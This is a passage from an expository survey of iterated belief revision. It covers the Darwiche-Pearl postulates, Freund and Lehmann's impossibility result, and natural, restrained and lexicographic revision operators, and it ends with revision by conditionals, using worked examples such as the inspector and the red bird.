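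If B entails not-A, then (K * A) * B = K * B.

Under C2, an agent that learns A, and then something that contradicts A, should end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had learned only the second. Freund and Lehmann proved that no operation on belief sets can satisfy C2 together with Closure, Success, Inclusion and Preservation.

1. ⊤ entails not-⊥, so by C2, (K * ⊥) * ⊤ = K * ⊤ for every belief set K.
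2. By Success, K * ⊥ contains a contradiction, and by Closure it then contains every sentence. So K * ⊥ is the same set whatever K was.
3. The left-hand side of the equation in step 1 is therefore the same for every K, and so is the right-hand side, K * ⊤.
4. But if K is consistent, Inclusion and Preservation make K * ⊤ equal to K, since learning a logical truth changes nothing. All consistent belief sets would then have to be identical, which is false.

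The proof uses revision by a contradiction, and Friedman and Halpern doubt that it makes sense to speak of learning one. But the problem with C2 remains even if such inputs are forbidden, as the example of Tom and Liv shows. Once both have learned that the animal is a bird, they have the same belief set. If they then learn that it is either a bat or a squirrel, which contradicts "bird", C2 requires each of them to conclude what they would have concluded without first learning "bird": Tom that it is a bat, and Liv that it is a squirrel. An operation that takes only a belief set and a sentence must give them both the same answer, so it cannot satisfy C2.

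C2 therefore requires agents to act on information that their belief sets do not contain. Darwiche and Pearl accepted this consequence and, as Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020) recount, removed the inconsistency in 1997 by letting revision operate on epistemic states. An operator now takes an epistemic state E and a sentence A and returns a new epistemic state, E * A. If Bel(E) is the belief set of E, we can restate the AGM postulates with Bel(E) in place of K and Bel(E * A) in place of K * A. Tom and Liv can now respond differently to the ranger because they are in different epistemic states. Freund and Lehmann's proof now fails at step 2, because agents who revise by a contradiction all come to believe every sentence but need not all be in the same epistemic state.

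The Congruence postulate needs more care. When revision operates on belief sets, two agents with the same beliefs who learn equivalent sentences must end up with the same beliefs. Darwiche and Pearl require this only of agents in the same epistemic state:

If E = F, and A and B are logically equivalent, then Bel(E * A) = Bel(F * B).

Booth and Meyer found this version too weak, because it applies only to the belief sets after one revision. An agent might hear "it is a bird" or the equivalent "it is not the case that it is not a bird". Either way the agent comes to believe that the animal is a bird, but the two wordings may leave the agent with different orderings. If the agent then learned that the animal was not a bird, it might conclude that the animal was red in one case and not red in the other. Booth and Meyer therefore require equivalent sentences to produce the same ordering, and they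 conjecture that Darwiche and Pearl intended this.

Darwiche and Pearl also left open what an epistemic state is. *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (2022) notes that they assume only that every state determines a logically closed belief set. Anyone who describes an operator therefore has to specify which states it operates on. Several authors have independently rediscovered this gap. For most purposes, an epistemic state can be a plausibility ordering or a ranking function. Lehmann had already proposed in 1995 that it is the sequence of everything the agent has been told.

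Freund and Lehmann drew the opposite lesson from their proof. They kept revision as an operation on belief sets and added a postulate under which K * A does not depend on K if K contains not-A. An agent then has a fixed stock of assumptions about what is normally the case. When news contradicts its beliefs, it drops them and adopts the news along with whatever normally goes with it. In their example, someone expects rain in both Paris and Orléans, but also assumes that Orléans is dry whenever the sky over Paris is cloudless. On learning that there are no clouds over Paris, they conclude that Orléans is dry. Freund and Lehmann argue that such assumptions are, and should be, more stable than beliefs. A physicist who changes a theory because of an experiment does not usually change the method for deciding which parts of a theory to give up.

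Their postulate implies C1, C3 and C4, and also C2 when the agent already believes not-B. But it makes agents forget much of what they believed. If two people who both believe that it is not raining learn that it is, they must end up with the same beliefs, however much they disagreed before. Jin and Thielscher object that prior beliefs should play a major role in revision, and that the postulate still allows amnesic revision. Freund and Lehmann suspected that the AGM framework was unsuitable for studying repeated revision.

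### The four postulates

Suppose an inspector has four suspects, exactly one of whom is guilty. The butler is the most plausible culprit, followed by the cook, the driver and the gardener. The butler and the cook live in the house, and the other two live elsewhere. In the postulates, A is the sentence the agent learns first, B is the one it learns next, and E * A * B is short for (E * A) * B.

- **C1.** If B entails A, then Bel(E * A * B) = Bel(E * B). Learning part of the news in advance makes no difference. On hearing that it was the driver or the gardener, the inspector would suspect the driver. This should still be so if the inspector has already heard that it was not the butler.
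- **C2.** If B entails not-A, then Bel(E * A * B) = Bel(E * B). News that contradicts an earlier report cancels it. If the inspector hears that the culprit lives elsewhere, and then that the culprit lives in the house, the butler should be the main suspect again.
- **C3.** If A is in Bel(E * B), then A is in Bel(E * A * B). If B would lead the agent to believe A, it should still do so after the agent has learned A. On hearing that it was the cook or the driver, the inspector would suspect the cook, and so believe that the culprit lives in the house. Evidence that the culprit does live there should not change this.
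- **C4.** If not-A is not in Bel(E * B), then not-A is not in Bel(E * A * B). Learning A must not turn B into a reason to reject A. Suppose that the inspector finds the cook and the driver equally plausible, and so would have no view, on hearing that it was one of them, about where the culprit lives. Evidence that the culprit lives in the house should not lead the inspector to pick the driver.

When B settles whether A is true, C1 and C2 require the agent to accept the same conditionals B ⇒ C after learning A as before. C3 requires an agent who already accepts B ⇒ A to keep it after learning A, and C4 prevents the agent from acquiring B ⇒ not-A. Jin and Thielscher point out that none of the four requires the agent to acquire a new conditional belief.

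The postulates are independent of one another. For each of them, *Darwiche & Pearl (1997)* lists a small revision that obeys AGM and the other three but violates that one. Two of these revisions fit the inspector's ranking:

| Culprit | Before | After "not the butler", violating C1 | After "lives in the house", violating C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| butler | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cook | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| driver | 2 | 2 | 2 |
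| gardener | 3 | 1 | 3 |

In the third column, the inspector has heard that the butler did not do it and now suspects the cook. If the culprit then turns out to be the driver or the gardener, the inspector will pick the gardener, despite having learned nothing that counts against the driver. In the last column, the inspector would once have picked the cook over the driver, but evidence that the culprit lives in the house has made the two equally suspect. The agent who decided that the woman was poor violates only C2.

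*A note on Darwiche and Pearl* (Lehmann 1998) shows that C1 and C3 together have a consequence that Darwiche and Pearl had not noticed. If learning B would lead an agent to believe A, then learning A first makes no difference to what the agent believes after learning B. To see why, suppose that A is in Bel(E * B). By C3, A is also in Bel(E * A * B). The conjunction postulates imply that an agent who believes A after learning B would have the same beliefs after learning "A and B" instead. This holds whether the agent starts in state E or in state E * A. Since "A and B" entails A, C1 implies that learning "A and B" produces the same beliefs from either state. So if someone would infer from a wet street that it has rained, hearing about the rain first doesn't change what they believe after seeing the street.

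### What the postulates mean for the ordering

Darwiche and Pearl proved that each postulate corresponds to a condition on the plausibility ordering. An operator that satisfies the AGM postulates for epistemic states obeys C1 to C4 if and only if the ordering changes as follows whenever the agent learns A:

- **For C1**, any two worlds in which A is true keep their order.
- **For C2**, any two worlds in which A is false keep their order.
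- **For C3**, an A-world that was strictly more plausible than a not-A-world remains strictly more plausible.
- **For C4**, an A-world that was at least as plausible as a not-A-world remains at least as plausible.

The two conditions for C3 and C4 together mean that no A-world loses ground to a not-A-world.

C1 holds if learning A leaves the order of the A-worlds unchanged. If B entails A, every B-world is an A-world, so the B-worlds also keep their order, and the most plausible of them are the same before and after the agent learns A. These worlds determine what the agent believes on learning B, so Bel(E * A * B) = Bel(E * B).

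For the converse, suppose that C1 holds, and let v and w be any two A-worlds. In a finite language, some sentence B is true in v and w and in no other world. B entails A, so by C1 the agent would have the same beliefs after learning B whether or not it had learned A first. If it would then believe that the actual world is v, it ranks v as more plausible than w, and if it would consider both worlds possible, it ranks them equally. So learning A does not change the order of v and w.

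The same proof works for C2, with two worlds in which A is false. For C3 and C4, the proof compares a world v in which A is true with a world w in which A is false. An agent that learns B, the sentence true only in v and w, comes to believe A exactly when v is strictly more plausible than w, and not-A exactly when w is strictly more plausible than v. C3 therefore requires that if v is strictly more plausible than w before the agent learns A, it remains so afterward, and C4 requires the same when v is at least as plausible as w.

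When the agent learns that the woman is not smart, AGM requires "not smart, rich" to become the most plausible world. C2 requires "smart, rich" to stay more plausible than "smart, poor". The agent can still place "not smart, poor" above both of these worlds, level with either one, between them, or below both. That leaves five of the thirteen orderings of the three worlds below the top, and in all five the agent would believe that the woman was rich on learning that she was smart after all.

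More generally, the postulates leave open how far A-worlds rise past previously more plausible worlds where A is false. In the example, they leave open what the agent would think on learning that the woman was either both smart and rich or neither.

### An operator on ranking functions

To show that their postulates are consistent with AGM, Darwiche and Pearl defined an operator that satisfies all of them. It works on ranking functions. When the agent learns A, the new rank of a world w is

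κ(w) − κ(A), if A is true in w,

κ(w) + 1, if A is false in w.

The rule subtracts κ(A), the rank of the most plausible A-world, from the rank of every A-world. The most plausible A-world then has rank 0, and the differences in rank among A-worlds stay the same. Every other world becomes one degree less plausible. In the story of the smart, rich woman, the ranks change as follows.

| World | Before | After "not smart" | After "smart" |
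|---|---|---|---|
| smart, rich | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| smart, poor | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| not smart, rich | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| not smart, poor | 2 | 1 | 2 |

When the agent learns that the woman is not smart, it subtracts 1 from the ranks of the two worlds where she is not smart, because the lower of those ranks was 1, and adds 1 to the ranks of the other two. When it then learns that she is smart, it does the reverse and returns to its original state. It believes throughout that she is rich.

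The operator satisfies the AGM postulates because only the most plausible A-worlds end up at rank 0. It satisfies C1 and C2 because it shifts all A-worlds by the same amount and all not-A-worlds by the same amount, which preserves the gaps within each group. It satisfies C3 and C4 because every A-world gains at least one degree on every not-A-world. Booth and Meyer observe that this is more than C4 requires, since the operator always separates an A-world and a not-A-world that were tied, while C4 allows them to stay tied.

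The 1994 version of the operator, which Friedman and Halpern describe, differs from the later one only in leaving the ranks unchanged if the agent already believed A. Under the later version, an agent becomes surer of A each time a report confirms it, because the not-A-worlds move one degree further away. Jin and Thielscher's generalisation, *reinforcement revision*, replaces the one degree with any positive number, which stands for the strength of the evidence. Reports of the same fact from several independent sources then add up.

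The choice of the number 1 is hard to defend as a general policy. Friedman and Halpern ask why an agent should believe what it has just learned with only the lowest degree of firmness. Suppose we believed to degree 5, instead of 1, that the woman was smart. After one report that she is not smart and then one report that she is, we would believe she is smart only to degree 1. This is not an objection to C1 to C4, since many other operators satisfy them too.

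### Objections to C2

*Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* treats the four postulates as widely accepted principles. However, Stalnaker has proposed counterexamples to C1, and *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* finds a conflict between the postulates and an axiom about relevance. According to Jin and Thielscher, C1 is almost universally accepted and most of the controversy concerns C2.

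Their main argument for C2 is its similarity to C1. If learning A gives an agent no reason to reorder the worlds in which A is true, it is hard to see why it should give the agent a reason to reorder those in which A is false. C2 is also the only one of the four postulates that rules out amnesic revision, in which an agent throws away its old beliefs at every contradiction. An amnesic agent might start out believing that the woman is smart and rich. If it learns that she is not smart, and then that she is, it will have no idea whether she is rich. If it hears only that she is smart, it will still think that she is rich.

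Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez objected to C2 with an example that Jin and Thielscher retell. An electric circuit contains an adder and a multiplier, and an agent has no opinion about whether either works. It is told that both work, and then that the adder does not. The second report contradicts the first, so C2 requires the agent to believe only what it would have believed if it had heard the second report alone. It must therefore stop believing that the multiplier works, although nobody has questioned that.

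Jin and Thielscher reply that the operators Konieczny and Pino Pérez prefer are not revising by a sentence alone. These operators attach a plausibility ordering to each new sentence, so what the agent takes in is closer to a whole epistemic state. Darwiche and Pearl's own operator gives some support to this reply. Suppose that the agent learns in two separate reports that the adder works and that the multiplier works. Starting with all worlds at rank 0, the ranks after both reports are:

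| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| both work | 0 |
| only the adder works | 1 |
| only the multiplier works | 1 |
| neither works | 2 |

If the agent now learns that the adder is broken, the best remaining world is the one in which the multiplier works, so it still believes that the multiplier works. If the agent had instead learned from a single report that both were working, the last three worlds would all have rank 1, and it would lose this belief on learning that the adder is broken. Both cases satisfy C2.

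The example is a problem for C2 only if the agent should treat a conjunction as two reports. Treating it this way seems right when the conjunction summarises two separate tests, but less so when it rests on a single source that has turned out to be unreliable. The agent cannot tell from the sentence which case applies, and Darwiche and Pearl's framework has nowhere else to record this.

Friedman and Halpern think postulates like these cannot be judged until we specify what it means to learn something. If agents learn only truths, and come to know them, then no report can contradict an earlier one, so C2 never applies. If reports can be mistaken, C2 applies whenever a later report contradicts an earlier one, but then it is not obvious that the agent should always accept the latest report, as Success requires.

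### Why not keep every conditional belief?

C1 to C4 protect only some conditional beliefs, and no agent that learns from experience could keep all of them. Plain beliefs are a limiting case of conditional ones, so an agent that kept all its conditional beliefs could never give up a plain one.

It would also be unreasonable to keep every conditional belief fixed and let only plain beliefs change. A review of Craig Boutilier's paper *Iterated revision and minimal change of conditional beliefs* gives an example in which an agent believes only that Bob is not a Scotsman, and then learns that there is life on Mars. If it later learns that Bob is a Scotsman, it should still believe that there is life on Mars. But before it learned about Mars, learning that Bob is a Scotsman would have left it with no view on whether there is life there. So learning about Mars has to give it the conditional belief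 "if Bob is a Scotsman, there is life on Mars", even though it sees no connection between the two.

A small change to the example shows that an agent must sometimes give up conditional beliefs as well. Suppose the agent believes at first that Mars is lifeless, and would go on believing this whatever it learned about Bob, so it accepts "if Bob is a Scotsman, there is no life on Mars". When it learns that there is life on Mars, it should drop this conditional, because otherwise learning that Bob is a Scotsman would bring back its old belief about Mars.

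In both versions, "Bob is a Scotsman" implies neither that there is life on Mars nor that there isn't, so C1 and C2 do not apply. C3 does not apply because the agent would not have concluded from the news about Bob that there is life on Mars. In the original example, C4 prevents the agent from concluding that Mars is lifeless but allows it to have no view. In the changed version, C4 does not apply. The postulates therefore allow the sensible response in both cases but do not require it.

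Darwiche and Pearl accepted this gap because they saw no good way to close it by requiring that more conditional beliefs be preserved. Boutilier's natural revision changes conditional beliefs as little as the AGM postulates permit, but they rejected it because of an example in which an agent stops believing, for no good reason, that an animal is red.

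## Should an agent keep as many conditional beliefs as it can?

Boutilier thought an agent should keep as many conditional beliefs as it can, and in 1993 he proposed natural revision as the way to do so. When an agent learns A, it moves the most plausible A-worlds to the top, as the AGM postulates require, and keeps all the other worlds in their old order below them.

The inspector from the previous section suspects the butler most, then the cook, the driver and the gardener. After learning that the culprit does not live in the house, the inspector moves the driver to the top, because the driver is the most plausible suspect who lives elsewhere. The new order is driver, butler, cook, gardener.

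### What natural revision keeps

Boutilier worked out exactly which conditional beliefs the agent has after such a change. Suppose the agent has learned A, and consider any conditional B ⇒ C.

- If B is consistent with what the agent now believes, it accepts B ⇒ C exactly when C follows from its new beliefs together with B.
- If B contradicts what the agent now believes, it accepts B ⇒ C exactly when it did so before learning A.

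In the second case, B is false in all the worlds that moved to the top, so the B-worlds kept their old order and the most plausible of them are the same as before. The inspector, who now suspects the driver, would still suspect the butler on learning that it was not the driver. "It was the butler or the driver" is an instance of the first case. Learning this would once have led the inspector to suspect the butler, but it fits the new belief about the driver, so the inspector would now suspect the driver.

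No AGM revision can keep more conditional beliefs than natural revision does. When a conditional's antecedent B is consistent with the agent's new beliefs, the AGM postulates determine the result of a second revision by B, so all AGM operators keep and lose the same conditionals with that antecedent. When B contradicts the new beliefs, natural revision keeps every conditional with antecedent B and adds none.

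Chandler and Booth prove a similar result by counting. They compare two orderings by the Kemeny distance, a standard measure in voting theory. It is the number of pairs of worlds (u, v) for which one ordering, but not the other, makes u at least as plausible as v. Breaking a tie counts as one change, and reversing a strict ranking counts as two. Natural revision always yields an ordering closer to the old one than any other AGM revision does. All AGM revisions agree on every comparison that involves one of the new most plausible worlds, and natural revision leaves all other comparisons unchanged, so any other AGM revision changes at least one more.

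They also connect natural revision with rational closure, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor's method for completing a set of conditionals so that it corresponds to a plausibility ordering. Roughly, it makes every world as plausible as the conditionals allow. If A is consistent with what the agent believes, natural revision by A gives the same result as adding A to its conditional beliefs and taking the rational closure. An agent that revises this way draws only the conclusions about remote possibilities that its old conditionals and the new information require.

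### Sequences of news

Boutilier also showed that an agent using natural revision can replace any sequence of revisions with a single one. Suppose it has learned several things and now learns B. If B is consistent with its current beliefs, it adds B. If not, the second half of the theorem lets it ignore the last thing it learned before B and check B against the beliefs it had before that. It repeats this until it reaches a belief set consistent with B, and adds B there. If there is none, it revises its original state by B. Each time the agent adds a sentence, the conjunction postulates let it merge that sentence with the earlier ones. Its final beliefs are therefore those it would have formed by revising its original state once, by a conjunction of some of the things it learned.

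As a result, the order of the reports matters. Suppose the inspector hears first that the culprit lives elsewhere, and then that the driver didn't do it. Only the gardener fits both reports. After the first report, though, the inspector believes the driver did it. The second report contradicts that belief, so the inspector goes back to the original ranking and suspects the butler, who lives in the house. If the reports arrive in the opposite order, the inspector ends up suspecting the driver, whom the earlier report had cleared. In both cases the inspector ignores the earlier report, although the two reports are compatible.

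### The red bird

Darwiche and Pearl object to natural revision with an example in which this loss of earlier news is hard to accept. We see a strange animal that appears to be a bird, and we believe that it is one. As it comes closer, we see clearly that it is red. A bird expert then examines it and concludes that it is not a bird. We should still believe that it is red, because its colour has nothing to do with whether it is a bird.

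Suppose all four worlds are tied at the start. Learning "bird" puts the two bird worlds above the other two. Learning "red" then puts the red bird above the bird that is not red, and natural revision leaves the two non-bird worlds tied. This is state N from the first section. When the expert reports that the animal is not a bird, only the two non-bird worlds are left, so the agent has no view about the colour. It believes what it would have believed if it had heard the expert without seeing anything.

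If the agent had seen the colour first and the shape afterwards, it would still have believed "red" after the expert's report. But if it had then learned that the animal was not red, the agent would have had no view on whether the animal was a bird. The more recent observation is always the one more easily lost. Booth and Meyer quote Rott's remark that natural revision accepts the latest input without reservation but treats the one before it "with utter disrespect".

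The agent goes wrong when it sees the colour, before the expert arrives. Until then, it has no opinion about what colour the animal would be if it were not a bird. Seeing that the animal is red should lead it to form the conditional belief not-b ⇒ r. According to Jin and Thielscher, we acquire this belief as a side-effect of the observation. C1 to C4 leave it optional, but natural revision rules it out. An agent that changes its dispositions as little as possible keeps its lack of opinion as firmly as its conditional beliefs. Here the lack of opinion is only ignorance, which the agent now has evidence to remove.

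### Restrained and lexicographic revision

Two other operators avoid this result. All three put the most plausible A-worlds at the top, but they order the remaining worlds differently.

- **Natural revision** keeps the old order of all the other worlds.
- **Restrained revision** keeps the old order of all the other worlds, except that it breaks ties between an A-world and a not-A-world in favour of the A-world.
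- **Lexicographic revision** puts every A-world above every not-A-world, and keeps the old order within each group.

Lexicographic revision is mainly the work of Abhaya Nayak in the early 1990s, and Booth and Meyer introduced restrained revision. *Iterated belief revision* (2025), a comparison of these and other operators, proves that natural and restrained revision coincide whenever all the worlds in which the news is true are equally plausible. Lexicographic revision then gives the same ordering too, so all three agree on the first step of the red bird story. They part ways when the agent sees that the animal is red:

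| World | After "bird" | Then "red", natural | Then "red", restrained | Then "red", lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird, red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bird, not red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| not a bird, red | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| not a bird, not red | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Restrained revision leads to state R. In the last two columns, the red non-bird is more plausible than the non-bird that is not red, so the agent still believes "red" after the expert's report. By Chandler and Booth's count, when the agent learns "red", natural revision changes one comparison, restrained revision two, and lexicographic revision four.

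Restrained and lexicographic revision give different results if the expert reports only that the animal is not a red bird. The agent then has to give up either "bird" or "red". Under restrained revision, the most plausible remaining world is one where the animal is a bird but not red, so the agent keeps "bird". Under lexicographic revision, it is one where the animal is red but not a bird, so the agent keeps "red". If all worlds start out tied, restrained revision gives priority to the older observation and lexicographic revision to the newer one. Keeping "red" is the better choice in this story, since we saw the colour clearly and only had an impression of a bird. But if we had seen the colour first, lexicographic revision would have kept "bird", however poor our view of it was.

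Under all three operators, an agent that learns A and then B ends up with the beliefs it would have formed from a single revision, either by "A and B" or by B alone. The operators differ in when the agent disregards A.

| Operator | The agent disregards A when |
|---|---|
| Natural | its beliefs after learning A rule out B |
| Restrained | its beliefs after learning A rule out B, and learning B instead would have led it to rule out A |
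| Lexicographic | A and B logically contradict each other |

The first row follows from Boutilier's theorem. Booth and Meyer prove the second and credit the third to Nayak and colleagues. Each row's condition is harder to meet than the one above it. In the red bird story, "not a bird" conflicts with what the agent believes after seeing the colour, but learning it would not have led the agent to rule out "red", so natural revision disregards the colour while restrained revision keeps it.

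Restrained revision also gives up no conditional belief that natural revision keeps, because it produces the same ordering with some of the ties broken. Breaking ties can only reduce the set of most plausible B-worlds, so anything that was true in all of them is true in all that remain. So the aim of keeping as many conditional beliefs as possible is no reason to prefer natural revision to restrained revision. Natural revision changes fewer comparisons only because it leaves out the new conditional beliefs that restrained revision adds.

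Lexicographic revision does give up old conditional beliefs. Before the agent saw the animal's colour, it would still have believed the animal was a bird if it had learned that the animal was not a red bird. After lexicographic revision by "red", it would conclude from the same news that the animal was not a bird.

### The independence postulate

Booth and Meyer, and independently Jin and Thielscher, proposed a further postulate to exclude natural revision. Jin and Thielscher call it Independence:

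If not-A is not in Bel(E * B), then A is in Bel(E * A * B).

If learning B alone would not lead the agent to reject A, then an agent that learns A and then B should believe A. This rule combines the condition of C4 with the conclusion of C3, and it implies both. The corresponding condition on the ordering is that, when the agent learns A, any A-world that was more plausible than a not-A-world, or tied with it, becomes strictly more plausible than it.

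As with C3 and C4, the proof that the postulate implies the condition uses a sentence B that is true only in the two worlds being compared. An agent that learned B alone would not reject A, so after learning A and then B it must believe A. The A-world must therefore have become strictly more plausible. For the converse, suppose the agent would not reject A if it learned B alone. Then one of the most plausible B-worlds is an A-world, and it is at least as plausible as every B-world in which A is false. After the agent learns A, this world is strictly more plausible than all those other B-worlds, so A is true in all the most plausible B-worlds.

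Natural revision fails this test in the red bird story. Suppose an agent believes only that the animal is a bird. If it then learned that the animal was not a bird, it would have no view about the animal's colour, so it would not reject "red". Independence therefore requires the agent to believe "red" after learning first "red" and then "not a bird". The failure comes from the tie between the two non-bird worlds. If no two worlds tie, natural revision is the same operation as restrained revision and also satisfies Independence.

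Jin and Thielscher describe the failure as an unwanted dependence between beliefs. The belief "red" depends on "bird" if the agent would stop believing "red" on learning that the animal was not a bird. To avoid this, the agent has to believe "bird or red" more firmly than "bird", as it does in state R. Natural revision gives the new belief the lowest degree of firmness and does not make the disjunction firmer, so "red" becomes dependent on "bird" although the agent sees no connection between them.

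The postulate applies even when the agent already believes the news. An agent in state N that looks again and confirms that the animal is red has no reason to change its plain beliefs. Under natural revision its ordering doesn't change either, so it could look any number of times and still lose its belief that the animal is red as soon as the expert spoke. Restrained revision breaks the remaining tie at the second look and takes the agent from N to R.

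Booth and Meyer call an operator admissible if it satisfies C1, C2, Independence and the AGM postulates, with their stronger version of Congruence. Restrained revision makes the fewest changes of any admissible operator, and lexicographic revision makes the most. Darwiche and Pearl's operator on ranking functions is also admissible, so it is surprising that they did not propose Independence themselves.

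Later work has mostly excluded natural revision. *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (2018) adds to the Darwiche-Pearl postulates in a way that, as Chandler and Booth point out, allows restrained and lexicographic revision but rules out natural revision. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) extends Independence to agents with beliefs about one another's beliefs. In that setting, Independence still implies the counterpart of C4 but no longer implies the counterpart of C3.

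### In defence of natural revision

*Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (2023) partly defends natural revision. An agent that uses it believes the news only under the conditions that, as far as it knows, currently hold, which is right in some cases and wrong in others.

Natural revision gives the sensible answer in the following case. Someone believes that the thermometer outside is working, looks at it, and comes to believe that it is freezing. Then they learn that the thermometer is broken, so they should no longer have a view about whether it is freezing. Independence, however, requires them to go on believing that it is. Formally, this is the red bird story with "the thermometer works" in place of "bird" and "it is freezing" in place of "red".

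Defenders of Independence can reply that the person first learned that the thermometer showed a temperature below zero, not that it was freezing. Suppose we add a sentence for the reading to the language, and the person initially thinks that a working thermometer is accurate and that a broken one could show anything. After restrained revision by the reading, and then by "the thermometer is broken", the person still believes that the thermometer showed a temperature below zero but has no view about whether it is freezing. This reply works only if the agent records what it observed separately from what it inferred. If the input is just "it is freezing", the operator has to treat the thermometer case and the red bird case alike.

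Booth and Meyer also find a use for natural revision. They show that restrained revision amounts to breaking all ties in the old ordering in favour of the news, which Odile Papini studied as "backwards revision", and then applying natural revision to the result. Breaking ties never reverses a strict ranking, so the agent may still not believe the news after that step. Natural revision then makes the agent believe it with the least possible change to the ordering. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) also describes restrained revision as a refinement followed by natural revision. On this view, minimal change is a good rule for the last step, once the agent has used the news to break ties.

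### Older beliefs or newer ones?

Restrained and lexicographic revision give different results when an agent has an old belief and then learns two things, one after the other, where any two of the three are compatible but all three together are not. Both rules require the agent to accept the latest news. Under restrained revision the agent then gives up the first piece of news, and under lexicographic revision it gives up the old belief. Each answer looks right in some examples.

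| Old belief | Learned first | Learned second | Better to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal is red, as we can clearly see | A local says: if it is red, it is a bird | It is not a bird | what the local said |
| The animal is red, as far as we can tell | A bird expert says: if it is red, it is a bird | It is not a bird | "it is red" |
| If Bob has told a lie, he is not a good person | Bob is a good person | Bob has told a lie | perhaps "Bob is a good person" |
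| Exactly one of John and Mary did the murder | John did it | Mary did it | "exactly one" |

The first two stories come from Booth and Meyer, who changed the details of their own example to reverse the verdict. The third comes from Jin and Thielscher, who use it to object to lexicographic revision. Alice's parents taught her as a child that liars are not good people, and after a first date with Bob she thinks he is good. A reliable friend then warns her that he is a liar. Lexicographic revision makes her give up what her parents taught her and keep her opinion of Bob. Jin and Thielscher think it at least as reasonable for her to change her mind about him.

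Darwiche and Pearl used the murder to argue against the postulate that distinguishes restrained revision from the other admissible operators. They said that if the evidence against John and the evidence against Mary are both persuasive, we should conclude that both were involved. Restrained revision leaves us believing that Mary did it and John did not. Booth and Meyer reply that this argument assumes newer information should take precedence over older information, which their first story shows is not always true. Darwiche and Pearl's own operator gives an answer between these conclusions. If we believed "exactly one" only to degree 1, we end up sure that Mary did it and with no view about John.

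The main argument for restrained revision is that it protects beliefs that the news hasn't contradicted. Booth and Meyer prove that if each piece of news in a sequence is, taken alone, consistent with the agent's original belief set, the agent keeps all its original beliefs. Lexicographic revision doesn't guarantee this, because whether A survives news of B depends only on whether the two sentences contradict each other.

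This protection can go too far. In an example that Booth and Meyer credit to a referee, a teacher believes that a boy in the class won a mathematics competition. The teacher interviews the boys one after another, and each reports that either he or one of the girls won. Each report is compatible with a boy having won, so under restrained revision the teacher always believes that the boy who spoke last won. Under lexicographic revision the teacher concludes after two interviews that a girl won, which is the conclusion the reports plainly support. Under Darwiche and Pearl's operator the teacher reaches the same conclusion after three interviews if the original belief had degree 1, since each boy's report makes it less plausible that another boy won.

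### When an old conditional belief stands in the way

Independence does not apply if the agent already had a conditional belief against the news. Nayak and colleagues give the example of an agent who believes that Tweety is a singing bird. The agent sees little connection between singing and being a bird, and would keep either belief if it lost the other. It learns first that Tweety is not a bird, and then that Tweety does not sing. Nayak and colleagues think it must conclude that Tweety is neither a bird nor a singer.

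Lexicographic revision has this result. Natural and restrained revision both make the agent believe again that Tweety is a bird, because they keep its initial conditional belief "if Tweety does not sing, Tweety is a bird" when it learns that Tweety is not a bird. The inspector who went back to suspecting the butler made the same mistake, if it is one. Restrained revision would not have helped there, because the inspector's ranking had no ties to break. Like the example about life on Mars, these cases are more direct evidence against keeping as many conditional beliefs as possible than the red bird example is.

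Jin and Thielscher answer that the agent may have had good reason to hold on to it. Perhaps it was initially very sure that Tweety was a bird if Tweety did not sing, and this belief may still be firmer than its belief in the report that Tweety is not a bird. The following ranks show two agents who differ in this respect:

| World | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| bird, sings | 0 | 0 |
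| not a bird, sings | 1 | 1 |
| bird, does not sing | 1 | 1 |
| not a bird, does not sing | 2 | 5 |

Under Darwiche and Pearl's operator, the first agent ends up believing that Tweety is not a bird, as Nayak and colleagues want, and the second ends up believing that Tweety is a bird after all. Each answer seems right for its agent. But the two agents have the same plausibility ordering, so any operator that uses only the ordering must give them the same answer. Under restrained revision both end up believing that Tweety is a bird, and under lexicographic revision both end up believing that Tweety is not. Booth and Meyer conclude that an agent should not always use the same operator, and that its epistemic state must contain more than an ordering to determine which one to use.

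## What if the thing learned is itself a conditional?

In every example so far, the agent has learned a plain sentence, but people also learn conditionals. The inspector suspects the butler most, then the cook, then the driver, then the gardener. Someone who knows the household might tell the inspector, "If it was the cook or the gardener, it was the gardener." This contradicts none of the inspector's plain beliefs, but it does contradict a conditional belief, because until now the inspector would have picked the cook from those two.

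In *Revision by Conditional Beliefs*, Boutilier and Goldszmidt (1993) took up the open problem of how to revise beliefs by a conditional. They had in mind an agent that acquires a new default rule or a new policy for changing its beliefs. When Chandler and Booth returned to the problem in 2020, there were still only a few proposals, and most depended on a disputed view of how to revise by plain sentences.

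An agent that learns A ⇒ B should at least accept it afterwards. This is the counterpart of the Success postulate, and it requires B to be true in all the most plausible A-worlds. No ordering can satisfy this if A and B contradict each other, so Chandler and Booth exclude such conditionals.

### Is it enough to learn the material conditional?

The simplest proposal is to treat "if A then B" as the plain sentence A ⊃ B, which any operator for plain sentences can handle. In the inspector's case, the material conditional is false only if the cook did it, so it is equivalent to "it was not the cook".

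Natural and restrained revision by this sentence change nothing, because the most plausible culprit other than the cook is the butler, who is already at the top, and there are no ties to break. The inspector would still pick the cook over the gardener. Darwiche and Pearl's operator does a little better. If the four suspects start at ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3, it moves the cook from 1 to 2, but the gardener is at 3. The inspector would have to hear the news three times before considering the gardener more plausible than the cook. Only lexicographic revision, which moves the cook to the bottom, makes the inspector accept the conditional after one report.

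In 1996, Nayak and colleagues proposed that learning a conditional is lexicographic revision by the material conditional. According to Paolo Liberatore's *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision*, they arrived at this through a method for updating probability distributions. Lexicographic revision by A ⊃ B always produces the conditional belief, because it makes every world where A and B are both true more plausible than every world where A is true and B is false.

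Chandler and Booth proved that, under mild conditions, lexicographic revision is the only operator that always leads an agent who learns A ⊃ B to accept A ⇒ B. The conditions are that the operator satisfies C1, C2 and the AGM postulates, and gives the same ordering for equivalent sentences.

The reason is that a single plain sentence is the material conditional of many different conditionals. "It was not the cook" corresponds to "if it was the cook or the gardener, it was the gardener", and equally to the same conditional with the driver or the butler in place of the gardener. An agent that accepted all of these on learning that it was not the cook would have to rank the cook as a less plausible culprit than everyone else.

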